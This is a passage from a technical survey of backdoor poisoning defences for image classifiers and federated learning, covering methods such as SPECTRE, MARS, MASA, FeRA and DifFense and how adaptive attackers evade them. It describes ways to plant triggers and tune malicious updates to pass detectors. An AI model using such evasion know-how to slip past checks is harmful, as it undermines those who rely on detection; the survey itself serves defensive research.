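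SPECTRE needs the poisoned share $\varepsilon$ as an input, although Hayase and colleagues report that its performance is not sensitive to how many examples it removes. The guarantee for its covariance estimate requires that clean representations follow a Gaussian distribution and that the number of samples grows as $d^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the representations have 4,096 dimensions, so $d^2$ alone is almost 17 million, while each class has 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the data to far fewer dimensions, and its success depends on keeping the ones that reveal the poison.

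### When poisoned and clean examples do not separate

These methods share an assumption that Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) named latent separability in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*. Under this assumption, poisoned and clean examples of the target class form separate clusters in the network's representations, while every other class forms a single cluster.

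Qi and colleagues give two possible reasons why poisoned examples usually separate from clean ones. The network may learn a response to the trigger so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image, or it may learn a shortcut that classifies triggered images without using their ordinary features. They designed two attacks that discourage both outcomes, so that the network has to weigh the trigger together with the rest of the image. The attacker controlled only a small part of the training data and could not otherwise influence training. The table shows the percentage of poisoned examples that each defence removed from CIFAR-10.

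| Defence | Six ordinary attacks | Adaptive attack, blended trigger | Adaptive attack, patch trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0 to 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Spectral signatures | 53.8 to 98.0 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| SPECTRE | 96.4 to 100 | 6.9 | 0 |

After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the two adaptive attacks still succeeded 69.0 and 94.8 per cent of the time, while the ordinary attacks succeeded at most 7.7 per cent of the time. Tran and colleagues had described spectral signatures as a property of all known backdoor attacks and a barrier to designing undetectable ones. Four years later, attackers could overcome that barrier without any control over training.

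The adaptive attacks still had limits. Without any defence, the blended attack succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for the ordinary attack it was derived from, so making the attack stealthier also made it less effective. Both adaptive attacks also became much easier to detect when the number of poisoned images rose from 150 to 1,000. Qi and colleagues still found a difference between poisoned and clean examples when they used their knowledge of which were poisoned to look for the best straight boundary between them. The defences failed because they could not find that boundary without knowing which examples were poisoned.

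Activation clustering did badly even on ordinary attacks, removing nothing in two of six cases. Subtle triggers may be part of the reason. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean representations separate poorly when the trigger is a single pixel. But Tran and colleagues removed single-pixel backdoors from the same dataset, and Hayase and colleagues found that the spectral test's success against such backdoors depended on the number of poisoned images.

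The other half of the assumption, that clean classes form one cluster, can fail even without an attacker. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched for inputs that act as triggers in networks nobody had attacked, and ran activation clustering on sets of images with and without these triggers. The silhouette scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers.

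### A trigger is a feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that defenders should expect such failures, because finding backdoors in a dataset is not a well-defined task until the defender adds assumptions.

They define a feature as any function $\phi$ that returns 1 if an input has some property and 0 if it does not. "Contains cat ears" is a feature, and so is "contains a small red square in the corner". Every trigger therefore corresponds to a feature, and the poisoned examples are among those that have it.

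The next premise is that ordinary but rare features can work as triggers. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then tended to make the trained network classify it as a cat. The labels on the altered images were still correct, and a real photograph of a cat in a hat could exist. In a second example, they left the training data unaltered, and adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make a network trained on ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball". They also cite earlier work in which deer antlers had a similar effect on CIFAR-10 classifiers.

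The last premise is that clean data follows a known distribution. Classical methods for finding contaminated data rely on this for their guarantees, and often assume a distribution close to a bell curve. Researchers have hardly any formal description of how natural images are distributed, so a defender has no independent standard for calling hats on cats abnormal. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions, looking for a trigger is the same task as looking for hats, backgrounds or any other feature that correlates with a label.

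The hat is the better of the two main examples, because a picture with a tennis ball added does contain a tennis ball, so the network's answer is arguably correct. But the researchers pasted in computer-generated hats, and they say only that the results are somewhat realistic, though better editing could presumably fix that.

### Four assumptions and how they fail

Khaddaj and colleagues group existing defences by what they assume. The first group assumes latent separability, which Khaddaj and colleagues say fails under the attacks by Qi and colleagues.

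Defences of the second kind assume something about the trigger itself, for instance that it changes only a small part of the image. An attacker can then choose a large but unremarkable trigger, such as the hat.

The third assumption is that poisoned examples do not help the network classify clean ones. This is plausible for stop signs labelled as speed limits, and it has the advantage of not depending on what the trigger looks like. It fails for clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct. If the trigger is a hat, for example, a picture of a cat wearing the hat and labelled "cat" still helps the network learn to recognise cats.

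The fourth assumption is that every feature the network needs for good accuracy appears in more clean examples than the attacker can poison. If this holds, a defender can train many networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote, which guarantees that a limited number of poisoned examples cannot change the result. But real datasets contain many useful features that appear in only a few examples, such as the features of a rare dog breed. A defender who wants to keep the network accurate can therefore guarantee protection only against small attacks.

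These failures differ in severity. The second and third occur only if the attacker chooses a suitable trigger or keeps the labels correct. In the fourth, the guarantee holds up to its stated limit, so no unexpected attack gets through, but the defender must give up either accuracy or coverage.

### The strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a fifth assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more example with the feature changes the trained network. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the network's average output on examples with feature $\phi$ when exactly $k$ other examples with that feature were in its training set. The output here is the margin by which the network prefers the given label to its closest rival. The strength of the feature is

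$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

The defender trains networks on random subsets, each containing a fraction $\alpha$ of the data. If $p$ examples contain the trigger, the defence assumes that the trigger's strength at $k = \alpha p$ exceeds that of every other feature that appears in $p$ examples by some positive amount.

The justification given is that a backdoor has to be strong to be useful. The network should not respond to the trigger without poisoned examples, and should respond reliably with all $p$ of them, so its output has to rise steeply at some point as poisoned examples are added. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the attacker's feature.

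This reasoning guarantees a steep rise somewhere between 0 and $p$, but the assumption requires one at $\alpha p$. Suppose the margin rises from −5 to 5 as the first 40 of 100 poisoned examples are added, then stays level. Random halves of the data contain about 50 poisoned examples each, so the trigger has a strength of zero there even though the backdoor works perfectly. Something like this happened in one of the eight experiments by Khaddaj and colleagues, where the attacker had poisoned 5 per cent of the data. They fixed it by training on subsets of 30 per cent of the data instead of 50. But they found the cause by measuring the trigger's strength, which a defender cannot do without knowing the trigger.

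With that adjustment, the method worked in all eight experiments, half of which used clean-label attacks. It raised accuracy on images with the trigger from as low as 10.67 per cent to between 83 and 85 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by between 1.6 and 3.3 percentage points, partly because the method always removes at least 10 per cent of the data. It would do this even without an attack, since every dataset has a strongest feature. Each experiment required training 100,000 networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors even with small images. A federated server could vary which clients take part but not which examples they use, and it could hardly repeat a whole federated training run 100,000 times.

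SPECTRE did badly in the same experiments. Against an ordinary attack with wrong labels, accuracy on triggered images was 20.17 per cent with SPECTRE and 19.90 per cent without a defence. Qi and colleagues had found SPECTRE nearly perfect against ordinary attacks on the same dataset. The two groups used different networks and different amounts of poison, and neither group explains the conflict. The results may differ because latent separability depends on the network and how it is trained, as well as on the attack.

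### How much the argument proves

Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim of indistinguishability with examples rather than a theorem. A dataset with many cats in hats could come from owners who dress up their cats or from an attacker. A detector given only the dataset must classify it the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Bareilles and colleagues used the same kind of reasoning to show that every aggregation rule needs an honest majority.

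This shows that no detector can work without assumptions, but detection can still be possible, and the paper's own detector is evidence that it often is. The assumptions can also be reasonable. Someone who maintains a dataset of traffic signs knows that a stop sign with a sticky note on it is still a stop sign, and can use that knowledge even though it isn't in the data. The origin of the examples may help too. If all the images of cats in hats came from one account registered last week, a defender would have good reason to suspect them.

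A defender might also decide that it doesn't matter whether a feature was planted. If adding a hat to any picture makes the network classify it as a cat, the network has a fault either way. The defender would then look for features with too much influence, which is close to what Khaddaj and colleagues do. But many strong features are useful. Antlers are a good reason to classify an animal as a deer, and a network trained without them would be less accurate.

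The most obvious objection is that many backdoors involve wrong labels, while natural features don't. Khaddaj and colleagues define a feature by the input alone, which leaves out the often informative relation between input and label. A stop sign labelled as a speed limit conflicts with the correctly labelled stop signs in the dataset, and the reclassification test by Chen and colleagues uses this conflict. For attacks of this kind, it is too pessimistic to conclude that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features, provided that the rest of the data is good enough to establish the right label.

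Wrong labels do not expose every backdoor attack, though. Clean-label attacks avoid them, and Hayase and colleagues describe versions that blend images of two classes, so that a human inspector would accept either label. Honest datasets also contain labelling mistakes, some of them systematic. Wrong labels help only detectors that take labels into account.

In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public image collections for objects that often appear beside other objects, such as jeans, chairs and wheels, and turned them into triggers by relabelling the pictures that contained them. Activation clustering identified 9.7 per cent of the poisoned images. Spectral signatures identified 65 per cent, but removing the flagged images and retraining reduced the attack's success by only 4 per cent on average.

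These numbers probably overstate how much protection a natural trigger gives. In the standard setup, the datasets had about ten classes, and a fifth of all training images were poisoned and given the same target label. If the classes were of similar size, poisoned images would have outnumbered clean ones in the target class by more than two to one. Both detectors rely on poison being a minority within its class, so they might have failed with an artificial trigger too. A person checking the labels would have noticed that most of the images in the class were mislabelled.

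### What a federated server can use instead

In federated learning, the server sees neither inputs nor labels. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) points out that attackers don't need to keep their labels correct, because nobody will inspect them. The server therefore lacks the evidence that most clearly distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature.

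The argument about cats in hats also applies to updates. If an attacker fills a client with such pictures and then trains exactly as instructed, the update is the same as that of an honest client with the same pictures, so no test of updates can distinguish them. The server knows which client sent each update, but when clients' data differ, honest clients can also send unusual updates.

Clients could run activation clustering or SPECTRE on their own data. This would protect an honest client whose data someone else had tampered with, but a malicious client could skip the test or lie about the result. Defenders have therefore looked for indirect ways to find out what clients trained on.

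DeepSight tries to estimate from a client's update how varied the client's training data are. The server computes how strongly training changed different parts of the model, and how far the client's predictions on a set of auxiliary inputs differ from those of the shared model (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Your Privacy My Cloak*). A client that trained mostly on one class will mainly have changed the parts that produce that class. According to *SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025), DeepSight assumes that backdoored clients have less varied data than honest ones.

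That assumption can fail for both honest and malicious clients. An honest clinic that treats a single disease has very uniform data, and an attacker can mix poisoned examples with plenty of varied clean ones. Zhu and colleagues tested DeepSight against a plain backdoor that used such a mixture, with one attacker among 100 clients with non-identical data. On CIFAR-10, DeepSight lowered attack success only from 67.03 to 65.41 per cent. Multi-Krum and FLAME both reduced it to below 1 per cent, so the malicious updates were distinguishable by distance and by angle, but apparently not by the variety of the data behind them.

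DeepSight works better when there are more attackers. Li and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits with 30 clients per round, where honest clients added privacy noise to their updates and attackers did not. With six attackers, it kept all the honest updates and only 4 per cent of the malicious ones. With two attackers, it kept 73 per cent of the malicious updates, and the backdoor succeeded 68.18 per cent of the time. These results and the one for a single attacker suggest that DeepSight needs malicious clients to form a recognisable group, though Li and colleagues' experiment is a special case because the attackers added no noise.

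CrowdGuard and FLShield send candidate models to clients, who test the models on their own data and vote on whether they look malicious. This lets the server check models against far more real data than it could collect itself. Both defences assume that most voters are honest and that their data reveal the backdoor.

The second condition is hard to meet because the voters do not have the trigger and have to rely on side effects of the attack. An honest model may also look bad to a voter because it comes from a client with different data. In the experiment with six attackers, FLShield kept 45 per cent of the malicious updates and 44 per cent of the honest ones, no better than chance, and the backdoor succeeded 91.89 per cent of the time. The privacy noise may have hampered the voters, so this is weak evidence about FLShield in a system without that noise. Li and colleagues did not test CrowdGuard.

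*Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* uses SPECTRE to separate malicious clients from honest ones. The server then trains a second model from scratch using only the clients it has accepted, and stops early so that the model has less time to learn any remaining backdoor. The paper proves that this prevents backdoors in a simplified setting. The assumption of latent separability now applies to clients instead of images. SPECTRE already had too few samples with 5,000 images per class. A round may have only 10 or 30 clients, so the server can estimate their normal variation in only a few dimensions.

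**Holding clean data.** A server with its own trusted examples can use them as a reference that attackers cannot influence, and can also use them to repair a model. Defences differ widely in how many they need. Chen and colleagues criticised earlier defences for requiring between 10,000 and 60,000 trusted images of handwritten digits, whereas the detector by Kim and colleagues uses ten images. Either way, the server must assume that its examples resemble the clients' data, which is hard to check when clients differ and their data are private. An organisation that already had representative data from all its clients would have less need for federated learning.

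## Detectors that depend on how a backdoor works inside a model

A server that receives individual updates can also reconstruct each client's model by adding the client's update to the shared model. It can then run the model, retrain it or examine its neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. Several defences use this access to look for traces of the backdoor itself rather than for unusual updates. Each relies on an assumption about what a backdoor does to a model, and that assumption can be false.

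### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a 2019 defence for single models, assumes that a backdoor has a small trigger and that a defender can reconstruct it. For every class, the defender searches for the smallest change to the inputs that makes the model assign them to that class. Making a clean model classify stop signs as speed limit signs should take a large change, but in a backdoored model a change as small as adding a sticky note might be enough. The defender therefore suspects any class that needs an unusually small change.

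Wan, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *MARS*, explain why searching for triggers is poorly suited to federated learning. The search needs clean data, and substitute data may lead it to the wrong trigger. It may also fail to recover a complex trigger. It has to run separately for each client and each class, so a round with 20 clients and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet requires 20,000 searches.

The premise fails if the trigger is large or is a natural feature that no small patch can imitate. A small trigger also does not prove that anyone attacked the model. The ImageNet classifier that responded to tennis balls, for example, had not been attacked.

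### MARS: a few sensitive neurons

MARS does not need to find the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut through a small number of neurons, which react strongly when the trigger appears. Wan and colleagues define the backdoor energy of neuron $k$ as the average change in its output when someone adds the trigger:

$$BE_k = \mathbb{E}_x \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(\delta(x)) \rVert$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the same input with the trigger. The server has neither the inputs nor the trigger, so it cannot compute the energy. But Wan and colleagues prove that the energy is at most the product of the neuron's Lipschitz constant (the most it can magnify a change in the values it receives), the Lipschitz constants of all earlier layers, and the average size of the change the trigger makes to the input. MARS uses only the neuron's own constant, which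 the server can estimate from the weights.

The theorem supports this shortcut less than it seems to. The constant limits how strongly a neuron can react to any change, so a neuron that matters for the ordinary task may also have a high constant. Wan and colleagues drop the other factors because all neurons in a layer share them. This is true within one model, but MARS compares models from different clients, whose earlier layers differ.

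For each client, MARS lists the highest 5 per cent of constants in every layer, then splits the clients into two groups using the Wasserstein distance between their lists. For lists of equal length, this is the average difference between corresponding values after both lists are sorted. The lists (1, 2, 3, 4, 5) and (5, 5, 3, 2, 2) are 0.4 apart, while both are 2 away from (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Sorting matters because the same backdoor may occupy different neurons on different clients. If the two groups are very close, the server accepts all clients. Otherwise it rejects the group with the higher values, even if that group is larger.

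MARS needs neither clean data nor an honest majority. On CIFAR-10 it caught every attacker and rejected no honest client, even when 95 per cent of clients were malicious. Attack success stayed near 10 per cent, which is what a clean model would score, because Wan and colleagues include triggered images that already belong to the target class. When MARS listed all neurons instead of the top 5 per cent, it caught only 77 per cent of attackers, which supports the idea that only a few neurons matter.

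The rule that models with higher values are malicious is easier to break. Wan and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about MARS and trained their models to keep the constants low. When the attackers gave this goal enough weight, their values fell below the honest ones, and MARS accepted every malicious model and rejected 97.5 per cent of the honest models. A modified version that rejects the smaller group caught all of these attackers, but it again needs an honest majority, so neither version can handle a majority of attackers who know the defence.

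### MASA: faster unlearning

Xu, Zhang and Hu (2024), in *Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning*, assume that the parameters behind a backdoor have little effect when the input is clean. The main task then depends mostly on the remaining parameters, so a backdoored model should deteriorate faster when the server makes it unlearn that task. Their defence, MASA, measures how quickly models deteriorate during this unlearning.

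A client that holds only a few classes may also unlearn differently, simply because of its data. MASA therefore blends each client's update $u_i$ with the average update $\bar u$ before the test:

$$\tilde w_i = w_t + \lambda u_i + (1-\lambda)\bar u$$

In the main setting, $\lambda$ is 0.7, so the blend is still mostly the client's own update. The server then trains the blended model for five passes to do worse on a set of clean images and adds up its losses over those passes. It rejects clients whose total is at least one standard deviation above the median.

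That cut-off is so strict that, if losses followed a bell curve, about 16 per cent of honest clients would exceed it in a round without attackers. When attackers are present, their large losses increase the standard deviation, so most honest clients pass. In tests with non-identical data and 20 per cent attackers, MASA accepted 98.5 per cent of honest updates and 6.8 per cent of malicious ones.

MASA also needs enough clean images that resemble the clients' data. When the clients' data were not identically distributed, attack success was 0.77 per cent with 500 images on the server, 6.78 per cent with 125, 60.37 per cent with 100 and 99.99 per cent with 50. With identically distributed data, 50 images were enough. Xu and colleagues suggest using artificial images, which worked almost as well as real ones in their tests. But their image generator could produce the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and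 a group of hospitals may not have a comparable generator for its scans.

The attackers in these tests did not know the defence. Fenaux and colleagues point out that an informed attacker could run MASA's unlearning test on its own clean data and weaken its update until the update passes. They also outline an attack on MARS that spreads the backdoor over more neurons. They tested neither attack, but expect both to work because similar attacks defeated Krum and Multi-Metrics. It is still unknown whether an update weak enough to pass MASA would implant a backdoor.

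### BackdoorIndicator: triggers as unfamiliar inputs

BackdoorIndicator, published in 2024, assumes that inputs with a trigger lie outside the distribution of ordinary data, whatever the trigger looks like. It reports that planting a second backdoor with the same target label helps to preserve an earlier one. The server therefore plants a harmless marker by training the shared model to give chosen labels to images unrelated to the task, such as traffic signs in a classifier of animals and vehicles. If a client's model still assigns one of these labels to the matching images unusually often, the server concludes that the client has been training a backdoor with that label.

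*Coward* (2025), which proposes a different marker, identifies a weakness in this test. Neural networks tend to assign unfamiliar images to arbitrary classes with high confidence, so an honest client's model may appear to retain the marker when it has only assigned the same label by chance.

The premise also excludes edge-case backdoors, whose inputs are inside the normal distribution. Zhu and colleagues designed an attack that challenges the premise even for artificial triggers. Their attacker trains the model so that triggered inputs, though still unusual themselves, produce internal features that resemble those of genuine examples of the target class.

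### FeRA: representations that vary too little

FeRA, the defence in *Defending the Edge*, looks for clients whose models have unusually little variety in their internal representations. A backdoor has to send many different inputs reliably to one label, which should reduce that variety. The server runs 64 images through each client's model and the shared model, and records how the activations just before the final layer differ. Along the five directions with the most variation, these differences varied 68 per cent less on average for malicious clients than for honest ones.

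FeRA flags a client that ranks in the lower half for variation, the lower half for alignment with the shared model, and the top 40 per cent for similarity to another client. If these properties were independent, FeRA would flag one honest client in ten in a round without attackers. To limit the damage from wrongly flagging honest clients, FeRA shrinks flagged updates to a tenth of their size instead of discarding them.

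Another filter is an ordinary outlier test that flags clients whose representations vary unusually strongly, using a cut-off of six MADs above the median. FeRA needs it because the regularity filter assumes that backdoors reduce variation, and not all of them do. Anticipate, an attack that deliberately adds variation, succeeded 95.53 per cent of the time against the regularity filter alone and 1.84 per cent against both filters.

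The trace also depends on the network and on which layers the server examines. Another attack succeeded 1.35 per cent of the time when FeRA used the second-to-last layer, but 92.84 per cent of the time when it combined early, middle and late layers. FeRA was also less effective on shallow networks, where attacks succeeded about 4 to 15 per cent of the time, and when clients' data differed greatly.

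### DifFense step by step

*Backdoor Defense in Federated Learning Using Differential Testing and Outlier Detection* (Kim, Chen and Koushanfar, 2022) presents DifFense, a defence that compares the predictions of the clients' models. Honest and backdoored models agree on most ordinary images, so DifFense searches for images on which the models disagree. The method comes from software testing, where engineers look for inputs that make supposedly equivalent programs behave differently.

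The server starts with about 20 validation images and works through them one class at a time:

1. It runs the images through every client's model and averages each model's predictions, which gives one list of class probabilities per client.
2. It compresses each list to two numbers and splits the clients into two groups with k-means.
3. It alters the images to push the centres of the two groups further apart, then returns to the first step. It does this 20 times.
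4. It gives each client in the smaller group a score equal to the distance between the two centres. Clients in the larger group get twice that group's standard deviation.

The server then averages each client's scores over all classes and looks for outliers with a two-step MAD test. Let $q_i$ be the distance between client $i$'s score and the median score, and let $M_1$ be the ordinary MAD. If more than half of the clients have the same score, $M_1$ is zero, and an ordinary test would reject anyone who differed at all. DifFense therefore calculates a second value:

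$$M_2 = a\,M_1 + (1-a)\,\mathrm{median}\{q_j : q_j > M_1\}$$

where $a$ is the share of clients with $q_i \le M_1$. Those clients pass automatically. The server rejects any other client for which $q_i > 3M_2$.

Suppose nine of ten clients score 0.2 and one attacker scores 1.0. Then $M_1 = 0$ and $M_2 = 0.1 \times 0.8 = 0.08$. The attacker's distance of 0.8 is ten times $M_2$, so the server rejects it. If four of the ten clients are attackers scoring 1.0, $M_2$ rises to 0.32. Their distance is then 2.5 times $M_2$, and the server accepts all four.

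The size of the gap cancels out in this example, as it does whenever there are only two different scores. The test then rejects the smaller group if it contains less than a third of the clients. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar wanted small groups to look more suspicious, but as a result an honest majority may not be enough, and the server may reject a single honest client over a tiny difference. There are never more than two scores when the validation images come from only one class.

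### Results in 2022

The tests used 50 clients, one to three of them malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. In the most detailed experiment, the attackers labelled cars as aeroplanes if they had certain natural features, such as racing stripes. The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, with three attackers. The highest rates are taken from the period after the model had reached 85 per cent accuracy.

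| Defence | Average over training | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 3.6 | 98.8 |
| Median of each parameter | 4.29 | 96.8 |
| DifFense | 1.94 | 15.5 |

DifFense missed no attacker and rejected fewer than 7 per cent of honest updates. The averages make every method look better than it is, because with three attackers among 50 clients, about half of the rounds contained no attacker. The highest rates are more informative, and on those DifFense did far better than the other methods. Since it caught every attacker, its remaining 15.5 per cent is presumably ordinary mistakes on the test images, which came from only 15 photographs.

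The two-step test improved the results considerably. When the server used an ordinary MAD instead, it rejected 23.17 per cent of honest updates, and when it used separate MADs for scores above and below the median, it missed every attacker. However, Kim, Chen and Koushanfar compared the three tests on the kind of attack used in the main experiment, so it is uncertain whether the two-step test would also be best against other kinds.

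### What DifFense still has to know

Kim, Chen and Koushanfar describe DifFense as needing no prior knowledge of the attack. This is fair in that the server need not know the trigger, the target label or the number of attackers, but the defence still depends on several conditions.

DifFense assumes an honest majority, but the example with four attackers suggests that it sometimes needs more than a bare majority. At most 6 per cent of clients were malicious in the experiments, so the results don't show how well it works at 30 or 40 per cent. DifFense also sorts clients into a fixed number of groups, so the pigeonhole objection to AUROR applies to it too.

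Validation images from a single class were enough to catch every attacker, but the detector then rejected 8.87 per cent of honest updates, compared with 4.43 per cent when the images came from ten classes.

Querying every client's model is a bigger demand. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar argue that DifFense can work on encrypted models if the server can submit inputs and see the predictions. Under secure aggregation, though, the server has no individual model to query. If clients answered the queries themselves, an attacker could use a clean model to answer them.

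Altering the images also requires knowing how each pixel affects the predictions. A server that has the model's parameters can routinely calculate this. A server that receives only predictions could estimate it by changing one value at a time, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so 20 images and 20 repetitions would take more than 1.2 million predictions per client in every round. Some approximations need fewer predictions, but the paper does not describe one.

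Finally, the search works only if poisoning changes predictions more than differences in data do. Kim, Chen and Koushanfar only "speculate" that it does, and they tested just one fairly moderate level of difference between clients. If honest clients such as specialised clinics disagree more than attackers do, the search will amplify the wrong disagreement, because it pushes two groups apart without any information about why they differ.

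### What understanding the model would have to mean

To catch backdoors that nobody has seen, a detector would need to look for a property that every backdoored model has and clean models lack. Experiments with known attacks can show that a property often accompanies backdoors, but not that every backdoor must produce it. To show that, researchers would need to explain why a network cannot learn to respond to a trigger without developing the property, whatever its architecture, data and training method.

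A defender might instead try to work out from the weights what a model will do on every possible input. The defender would still need to know which behaviour is wanted, as the example of cats in hats showed.

The detectors described here have no such explanation. *Defending the Edge* concedes that its premise about reduced variation needs deeper analytical modelling. The theorem behind MARS gives an upper bound on how strongly a neuron can react, but doesn't show that a backdoor must raise the constants MARS measures.

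The premises behind MASA and FeRA are also hard to reconcile. MASA is based on Xu and colleagues' claim that the parameters behind a backdoor are nearly inactive on clean inputs. Yet FeRA runs clean images through the models and finds large differences between honest and malicious ones. Both defences worked against a simple artificial trigger on the same type of network and the same dataset, so at least one of the explanations is incomplete. Xu and colleagues accept that some parameters serve both the backdoor and the main task, which could resolve the conflict but weakens the premise behind MASA.

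Current knowledge of network internals offers useful clues, but no known property is one a detector could rely on for every backdoor. Better knowledge would still leave exceptions, because some backdoors provably leave no readable trace.

### Whether mechanisms generalise further than distances

It makes sense to base a detector on how a backdoor works inside the model, even if the detector can't cover every possible backdoor. Attackers can vary the length and angle of an update considerably, but they have to keep the backdoor. If the way the backdoor works leaves a trace, hiding that trace should weaken the attack, so the trace may also appear in new attacks, including those that imitate honest updates.

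Wan and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They compared defences on CIFAR-10 against scaled updates and two more sophisticated attacks, CerP and 3DFed. CerP adjusts the trigger so that the malicious model needs to change less. 3DFed adds decoys and infers from the shared model whether the server accepted its earlier updates. The table shows attack success rates as percentages; the rate for a clean model is about 10 per cent.

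| Defence | Scaled updates | CerP | 3DFed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.68 | 93.70 | 96.76 |
| Multi-Krum | 9.69 | 10.01 | 97.27 |
| FLAME | 8.74 | 10.59 | 97.50 |
| FoolsGold | 9.71 | 91.00 | 96.29 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 9.32 | 71.94 | 96.65 |
| MARS | 9.40 | 10.03 | 9.86 |

MARS also caught about 99 per cent of malicious models in two further attacks, A3FL and Chameleon. It caught all of them in an attack with a natural trigger, which made the model classify cars in front of striped walls as birds. Results for FeRA give some support to the argument that attackers must give something up to hide. When attackers limited their updates and aligned them with honest ones to evade FeRA's measures, the backdoor succeeded only 10.92 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10. When the informed attackers defeated MARS, the shared model's main-task accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which any server would notice.

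BackdoorIndicator also relies on a premise about how backdoors work inside a model, but it did much worse against CerP than Multi-Krum and FLAME, which compare updates. Wan and colleagues suspect that its designers tested this premise only against attackers who train without constraints. A premise about mechanisms can thus be as specific to familiar attacks as a premise about distances between updates.

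It is also unclear how much of MARS's success comes from the mechanism it assumes. Wan and colleagues tested it against Little Is Enough, an attack they used only to lower the model's accuracy, without a backdoor. Multi-Krum caught none of the attackers, but MARS caught all of them, even though there was no trigger for any neuron to react to. The constants MARS measures apparently reflect some broader irregularity in malicious models, and nobody has yet explained what it is or whether a new backdoor would have to produce it.

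## Unfamiliar attacks and attackers who know the defence

A detector can miss a backdoor because the attack is unfamiliar, meaning the detector's designers did not plan for or test that kind of attack. It can also miss one because an adaptive attacker has studied the detector and designed a model update to pass it. Research papers often treat these as one problem, but they need different remedies. Testing on more kinds of attack prepares a detector for unfamiliar ones, but helps much less against an adaptive attacker, who can choose the attack after the detector is finished.

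An attack can be unfamiliar even if the attacker doesn't know the defence, and an attacker who knows the defence can use a familiar attack. For example, someone who has never heard of the defence may happen to use an untested trigger, while someone who knows it in detail may use a plain white square and change only how the update looks. Knowledge of the defence also makes no difference unless the attacker acts on it, so *FedReview* (2024), which proposes a defence, considers attackers who exploit the defence method separately from those who do not.

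### What an attacker can know

Every client receives the shared model, so even the least informed attacker has its own data, its own training program and successive versions of the shared model. *XFED* (2026) assumes its attacker has nothing more. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) calls a similar case the most realistic one. It adds that the attacker can imitate phones with software on a laptop rather than break into real ones. Both papers study attacks that lower a model's overall accuracy, but an attacker planting a backdoor would have the same information.

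The difference between two successive shared models is the combined effect of the updates the server accepted, so an attacker can infer from it roughly what honest clients have been sending on average. Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, used this difference to estimate which parameters matter least to the main task, without seeing any other client's update.

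Attackers may also know more than this:

| What the attacker knows | How it could find out | How realistic this is |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data and the shared models | By taking part | Always the case |
| The server's rule | From publications or code, or by guessing | Likely |
| The rule's settings and the server's test data | From messages to clients, by estimation, or from an insider | Depends on the system |
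| Every honest update in the round, before sending its own | By intercepting traffic or breaking into the server | Unlikely with a well-run server |

Researchers use different names for these degrees of attacker knowledge. In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning* (2021), an attacker with full knowledge knows every client's training data and local model, as well as the aggregation rule. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), "global knowledge" covers only the number of honest clients and what they send to the server.

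It is reasonable to assume that attackers know the rule, because researchers publish their defences, often with code, and an attacker can prepare for several at once. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made this assumption in 2018, based on Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. They also pointed out that some systems send every client the maximum length of an update. If the server keeps its limit secret, attackers can estimate it by training honestly on their own data, since the server must accept updates like the ones this produces in order to learn from most clients.

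Seeing every honest update is much harder, because the attacker has to read them all and respond before the round closes. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* assumes that the attacker intercepts the updates on their way to the server. According to *FedReview*, this is possible if clients send updates unencrypted or all use the same key, and giving each client its own key could add substantial overhead. The objection about overhead is weak, since ordinary secure web connections already set up separate keys for every session. With a central server, an attacker would therefore need a serious security failure to see every honest update.

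Decentralised federated learning has no server, and clients exchange models directly. *BackDFL* (2026), a benchmark for this setting, notes that every client therefore sees its neighbours' updates. But the benchmark's attackers don't know the whole communication network, so they see only part of the traffic.

The earlier example with ten clients, where the server accepted updates with norms between 0.70 and 1.60, shows how much each degree of knowledge helps an attacker. An attacker who knows nothing about the test might send an update with a norm of 5.0, which the server rejects. One who knows the rule but can't see the other updates might train honestly on its own data, get a norm of 1.2, and send a malicious update with the same norm. One who also sees the nine honest updates can calculate the limit and send exactly 1.60. After averaging, the attacker who knows only the rule can shift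 the model by 0.12, and the one who also sees the honest updates can shift it by 0.16.

Knowing the rule therefore matters most in this example. Seeing the honest updates would matter more against Krum, which selects a single update based on its distances from the others, so an attacker who misjudges those distances has no influence in that round.

### Looking normal as a training goal

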